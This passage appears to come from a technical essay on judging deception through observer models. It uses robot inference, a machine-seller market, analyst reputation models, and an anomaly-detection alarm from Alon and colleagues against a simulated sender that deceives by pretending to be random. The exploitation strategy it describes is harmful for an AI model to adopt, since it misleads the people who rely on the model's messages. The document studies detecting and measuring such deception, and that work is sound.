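| Literal person | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Pedagogic person | 1/18 | 0 |

The worst result comes from treating a literal person as a teacher. Milli and Dragan prove that this pairing never does better than any of the others in a game where the person and the robot share a goal. The proof has three steps:

- The pedagogic robot responds as well as possible to a teacher, so with a teacher the literal robot can't do better.
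- The teacher acts at least as helpfully towards a literal robot as a literal person does, so replacing the teacher with a literal person can't improve the result.
- The literal robot responds as well as possible to a literal person, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot can't improve the result either.

The theorem doesn't settle which robot to build, because its ranking compares mistakes made with different people. In the grass example, the wrong assumption adds 1/12 to the error with a literal person and 1/18 with a teacher, so the literal robot is the better choice only if fewer than 60% of people are teachers. The theorem also assumes a shared goal. A buyer and a dishonest seller don't have one, but the arithmetic for the machine example still holds.

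Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Participants moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, over tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, so the robots had to distinguish between eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would see their route, and they also earned the learner's points.

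The pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers, as the theorem predicts. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when people were trying to teach, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that not everyone asked to teach did so as the pedagogic model predicted. It described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points and the literal robot's hardly changed. That didn't fully explain the result, so they concluded that people must also depart from the model in other ways.

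A model that predicts people's behaviour better can still lead to worse conclusions about what they know or want. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small example, which here becomes a record of nine machines. Sellers called two faulty machines "faulty" and one "fair", and they called two sound machines "fair" and four "sound". A tester compares two models of how sellers describe sound machines, which agree about faulty ones:

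| | Chance of "fair" for a sound machine | Chance of "sound" for a sound machine | Belief in sound after "fair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Model 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In both models, sellers call a faulty machine "faulty" with probability 2/3 and "fair" with probability 1/3, and the prior probability that a machine is sound is 1/2. The recorded messages are four times as likely under Model 1 as under Model 2. But two of the three machines called "fair" were sound, which matches the probability from Model 2. Both models give the correct meaning for the other two words, because sellers in this record never use them falsely. A tester who wants an observer model should therefore compare its predicted beliefs with those that observers report, as well as check how well it predicts the messages.

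### Reporting the verdict under several observers

If more than one observer is still plausible after measurement, the tester can give the verdict under each and treat any verdict that changes between them as unsettled. The numbers below show, for the half-honest machine seller, how much lower the buyer's belief in the machine's true condition is than it would be with the truthful seller.

| What the seller says | Literal buyer | Buyer who always expects half-lies | Buyer refitted to each seller | Verdict |
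|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sound" of a faulty machine | Flagged, 1 | Flagged, 2/3 | Flagged, 2/3 | Deceptive |
| "Sound" of a sound machine | Cleared, 0 | Cleared, 0 | Flagged, 1/3 | Unsettled |
| "Faulty" of a faulty machine | Cleared, 0 | Cleared, 0 | Cleared, 0 | Not deceptive |

The lie counts as deceptive under all three observers, though the size of its effect varies. The verdict on the true statement "sound" is unsettled only because of the refitted buyer. A tester who is judging single statements can leave that buyer out, and the verdict is then "not deceptive". A reader who disagrees can see which assumption to challenge.

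The rule is easy to abuse. Anyone who wanted to protect the seller could add a buyer who ignores him, and the verdict on his lie would become unsettled as well. The tester should therefore choose the observers before calculating any verdicts, and include only those that fit the measured beliefs or that the test's purpose requires.

Those measurements often don't need to be precise. With a fixed observer, the test flags the lie whenever "sound" leaves the buyer more confident that the machine is sound than "faulty" does. Suppose the tester asks 100 buyers about each word, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then about 0.04. If the averages are 0.75 for "sound" and 0.05 for "faulty", the verdict is safe. If they are 0.52 and 0.48, the tester should report the verdict as unsettled, even though only one observer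 model is in use. Lang and colleagues' theorem about small errors doesn't cover such verdicts.

Differences between buyers call for another kind of report, a count of how many the lie misleads. If 90 buyers in 100 believe the seller to some degree and 10 ignore him, the lie misleads the 90 and has no effect on the 10. The verdict isn't uncertain, because the tester knows who the observers are.

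## What changes when observers learn that the sender is truthful

A fixed observer represents what people believe at one moment. If a tester measures buyers' beliefs in spring and regulators start punishing dishonest sellers in summer, the measurements may be out of date by autumn. This resembles a case where the observer knows the sender's policy has been replaced, except that the enforcement may affect only some sellers and buyers may take months to learn of it.

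### More truthful sellers make each lie more effective

In the earlier market example, a share h of sellers are truthful and the rest call every machine "sound". Buyers know h but can't tell which kind of seller they are facing, so they assign probability 1 / (2 − h) to a machine being sound after hearing "sound" and 0 after hearing "faulty".

When h is 0, nobody says "faulty", and the first row of this table assumes that buyers would take it as an admission.

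| Share of truthful sellers | Belief in sound after "sound" | Lies per 100 machines | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 25 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 5 | 0.05 |

As honesty spreads, buyers are better informed overall because lies become rarer, but each remaining lie misleads its buyer more. The second column also gives the size of a lie's effect, since the truthful word would have left the buyer's belief at 0. A tester who relied on beliefs measured when half the sellers were truthful would put that effect at 0.67 even after it had risen to 0.91. The test would still flag the lie, unless it ignored effects below 0.7.

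The harm can change more abruptly. If a machine costs 50 and is worth 70 when sound and nothing when faulty, buyers buy only when 70/(2 − h) exceeds 50, so h must be above 0.6. When half the sellers are truthful, nobody buys and the lies cost buyers nothing. Once 61% are truthful, every lie costs a buyer 50. The truthful sellers make it worthwhile to buy a machine described as "sound", and the liars benefit because they use the same word.

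These beliefs depend on the share that buyers think is truthful. Publicity about a crackdown might convince them that h is 0.9 when it is really 0.5. They would then pay 50 for machines worth about 47 on average.

If regulators certify the truthful sellers and buyers can see the certificates, one observer model is no longer enough, because buyers fully believe a certified seller who says "sound" and learn nothing from an uncertified seller who says it. If a certified seller breaks the rules and calls a faulty machine sound, a buyer's belief that the machine is sound moves from 0 to 1, while the same lie from an uncertified seller moves it only to 1/2.

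### Stock recommendations

Investors face a similar problem with stock analysts, who may want to inform them or to please a corporate client of the analyst's employer. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, modelled investors who are unsure which kind of analyst they are reading. Any such doubt prevents the analyst from revealing everything. Analysts who share the investors' interests can credibly report bad news under certain conditions, but they can never credibly report good news.

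The machine example has the same asymmetry. Buyers fully believe "faulty" for any h above 0, but they don't fully believe "sound" until every seller is truthful. At h = 0.5, "sound" raises a buyer's belief by only 1/6, while "faulty" lowers it by 1/2. At h = 0.9, the rise is 0.41 and the fall is still 1/2. Blanes i Vidal (2003) found this pattern in a model and in a large database of earnings forecasts. Investors reacted more to bad news than to good, and the gap was larger when they had more reason to suspect bias. A tester who can observe reactions but can't survey anyone could check whether this gap has narrowed, which would suggest that trust has grown.

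In the early 2000s, American regulators settled enforcement actions against ten Wall Street firms whose research they had found to be tainted by conflicts of interest (Institutional Investor, *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research*). *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that optimistic recommendations became less frequent and more informative after the settlement and related rules. This matches the example, where the number of machines called "sound" falls from 75 in 100 to 55 as h rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the word becomes more reliable.

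But Kadan's team also found that neutral and pessimistic recommendations became more frequent and less informative, and that recommendations as a whole became less informative too. The machine example implies that recommendations as a whole should have become more informative. One possible reason for the difference is that many brokerages replaced a five-grade scale with a three-grade one at about the same time, so the wording of recommendations changed along with the analysts' honesty. A more favourable review by GAO, the audit office of the United States Congress, reported that studies generally associate the reforms with better recommendations.

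Analysts also began widely using a new label, "top pick", for some of the stocks they already rated a buy. Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues found in *Are Analyst “Top Picks” Informative?* that both institutional and retail investors trade in response to it. An observer model from before the settlement would have no belief for this label, and its belief for an ordinary "buy" might be too high, since an analyst who says only "buy" has now chosen not to say "top pick".

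Some investors may also need to update more than others. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, found that large traders discount the recommendations of analysts whose firms have ties to the company, while small traders don't. Large traders who learn that analysts have become honest therefore have a reason to stop discounting. A tester who remeasured only the small traders might conclude that nothing had changed, because small traders had no discount to drop.

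### Honest advisers who misreport

So far, the truthful sellers have told the truth regardless of what anyone thought of them, but an adviser who wants to be trusted later may not tell the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. If she says so, the policy maker is more likely to think she is racist and to discount her future advice. She may therefore recommend affirmative action, even though she and the policy maker want the same thing.

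In Morris's model, an adviser reports twice on a state that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Her information is right with probability γ, which is between 1/2 and 1. With probability λ she is "good" and shares the decision maker's interests. Otherwise she is "bad" and always wants the decision maker to believe the state is 1. The decision maker learns the true state after each decision and then reconsiders whether she is good or bad.

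In the second round she has no reputation left to protect. Leaving aside babbling, a good adviser then tells the truth and a bad one always says "1", so the decision maker's belief in state 1 after that message is

(1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ)

If advisers were never mistaken, γ would be 1 and this formula would match the one for the machine sellers, with λ in place of h. The belief rises with λ, so both kinds of adviser enter the second round wanting a good reputation.

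To see what this does to the first round, imagine an inspector who reports on machines and is right three times in four. The buyer thinks she is equally likely to be honest or to be a biased inspector who always says "sound". Morris's formulas then give these reputations after her first report:

| Inspector's report | Machine proves sound | Machine proves faulty |
|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | 3/7 | 1/5 |
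| "Faulty" | 1 | 1 |

The buyer's estimate of the probability that the inspector is honest falls from 1/2 to 3/7 even if she correctly says that a machine is sound. This is because biased inspectors say this about every sound machine, while honest ones, who make mistakes, say it about only three quarters of them. If she says "faulty", the buyer is sure that she is honest, even if she turns out to be wrong.

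An honest inspector who thinks a machine is sound therefore has to weigh this buyer's decision against the next one. With Morris's squared losses, and a biased inspector who cares equally about both decisions, the honest inspector does better to protect their reputation by saying "faulty" only if the second decision is more than about twelve times as important as the first.

Morris proves that if the second decision is important enough, the first report conveys no information. As good advisers say "1" less often, "1" becomes stronger evidence of bias and "0" becomes less informative, so a good adviser does less harm by falsely saying "0". Bad advisers also have less reason to say "1", because it damages their reputation more and persuades nobody. Eventually the decision maker can't learn anything from either message.

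Even a much milder version would make an observer model wrong. If honest inspectors said "faulty" about one in five machines they thought were sound, a buyer who heard "faulty" should believe the machine is sound with probability 1/3 instead of 1/4. A tester who assumed that honest inspectors always report what they think would overestimate how much the buyer learns from hearing "faulty".

This pressure depends on the situation. Morris notes that if advisers are never mistaken and care enough about the future, there is an equilibrium in which both good and bad advisers tell the truth. In that equilibrium, the decision maker treats any report that turns out to be false as proof of bias. The machine seller always knows the machine's condition, so if his buyers eventually discover it too, concern for his reputation can keep him honest. An adviser who likes telling the truth for its own sake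 is also more likely to distinguish herself from a biased one.

Reputation does not always push honest advisers in the same direction either. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) shows that it can lead unbiased experts to deliberately take the politically incorrect position. A company that requires its inspectors to be truthful, but pays them according to how honest customers think they are, should therefore check whether the inspectors remain truthful.

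### Noticing that an observer model no longer fits

Bayes' rule alone can't alert an observer to a kind of sender they never considered. It only moves probability among the kinds they did consider, so one of those always looks best, however poorly it fits. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) adds an alarm for this situation, in a framework called ℵ-IPOMDP (aleph-IPOMDP).

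They tested it on simulated players of a 12-round *ultimatum game*. In each round, a sender offers a receiver part of a sum of money. If the receiver accepts, the two split the money as proposed. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The receiver thinks the sender either makes offers at random or is one of two simple types that want to keep a certain amount. Refusing a low offer from a simple type is worthwhile because that type will then offer more. Refusing a random sender achieves nothing, so the receiver accepts whatever it offers.

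A more sophisticated sender can exploit this by pretending to be random. It starts with a generous offer, which the simple types would hardly ever make, and then offers very little. A random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers, so the receiver still mistakes the sender for a random one after the low offers.

The alarm runs two comparisons for each type of sender that the receiver knows about:

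- **Behaviour:** The program simulates many sequences of offers from that type and compresses each one with gzip, an ordinary program for shrinking files. It then compresses the real sequence. If the real sequence shrinks unusually much or unusually little, it doesn't look like the work of that type. Repeated low offers shrink too well to look random.
- **Reward:** The program simulates how much the receiver would have earned from that type so far, and checks whether the receiver's real earnings fall within the expected range.

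If a type fails either comparison, the program rules it out for the rest of the game. Once the program has ruled out every type, the receiver concludes that it doesn't understand the sender and refuses all further offers. This refusal costs the receiver money too, but a sender who can foresee it has a reason not to trigger it.

With the alarm, the sophisticated sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and make some better ones. Under one group of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Stricter settings caused false alarms against senders who really were random, and the receiver then lost income by refusing their offers. Alon and colleagues found no settings that worked best against every sender. They also assumed that the sender knew how the alarm worked and could plan around it, so the alarm reduced the deception but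 did not end it.

In a second game, the players didn't learn their payoffs until the end, so the program could compare only behaviour. The exploited player still detected the problem and switched to a cautious policy, after which neither player gained at the other's expense.

The alarm doesn't show what kind of sender has appeared, or even whether the change is bad, because the reward comparison also triggers it when the receiver earns more than expected. A buyer who expected half-lies could get an alarm when a seller becomes truthful.

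Both comparisons are useful in the machine market. The half-honest seller calls three quarters of machines "sound", and a truthful one calls half of them "sound". If a buyer expects the half-honest seller but hears "sound" only ten times in 20 machines, he has reason to doubt that expectation. The half-honest seller would say "sound" ten or fewer times only about 1.4% of the time. Counting words would not expose a seller who ignored the machines and said "sound" at random three quarters of the time. To catch him, the buyer would have to check how the machines turned out. Only half of the machines he called "sound" would be sound, compared with two thirds for the half-honest seller.

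Checking messages against outcomes works less well if the messages influence the outcomes. In *Learning about analysts*, Rüdiger and Vigier (2019) point out that an analyst's recommendations affect the asset prices that people later use to evaluate the analyst. A recommendation to buy can look correct partly because people followed it.

### Keeping the observer model up to date

These checks can show that sellers have changed, but the tester needs to know whether buyers' beliefs have changed, and either can change without the other. When a seller is secretly replaced, the new one talks differently, but the old observer model stays correct for a time. A false report that a seller has reformed changes buyers' beliefs and so makes the model outdated, even though he talks exactly as before.

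Along with the observers' measured beliefs, the tester should record the date, who the observers were, which messages they judged and what they had been told about the senders. It also helps to decide in advance which events will require a new measurement, such as a certification scheme, a publicised scandal, a new label or rating scale, or the arrival of a new group of buyers. A marked change in how often sellers use each word is also a reason to check, even if nobody has announced anything.

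After such an event, the tester can ask buyers again what they conclude from each word and compare their answers with the sellers' behaviour. Suppose sellers now call 45 machines in 100 "faulty". In the market where a share h of sellers is truthful, that number is 50h, so h is 0.9. If buyers' belief after "sound" is 0.8, they are acting as if h were 2 − 1/0.8 = 0.75. They have noticed only part of the improvement, so the tester should expect their beliefs to keep rising and measure them again later.

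Updating the model this way doesn't make the test circular, because each comparison still uses the same buyer for the actual seller and the truthful one, and only the date of the measurement changes. For the same reason, the tester should judge an old statement by the beliefs buyers held when they heard it. A lie told when half the sellers were truthful moved the buyer's belief from 0 to 0.67, and later improvements in the market don't change that.
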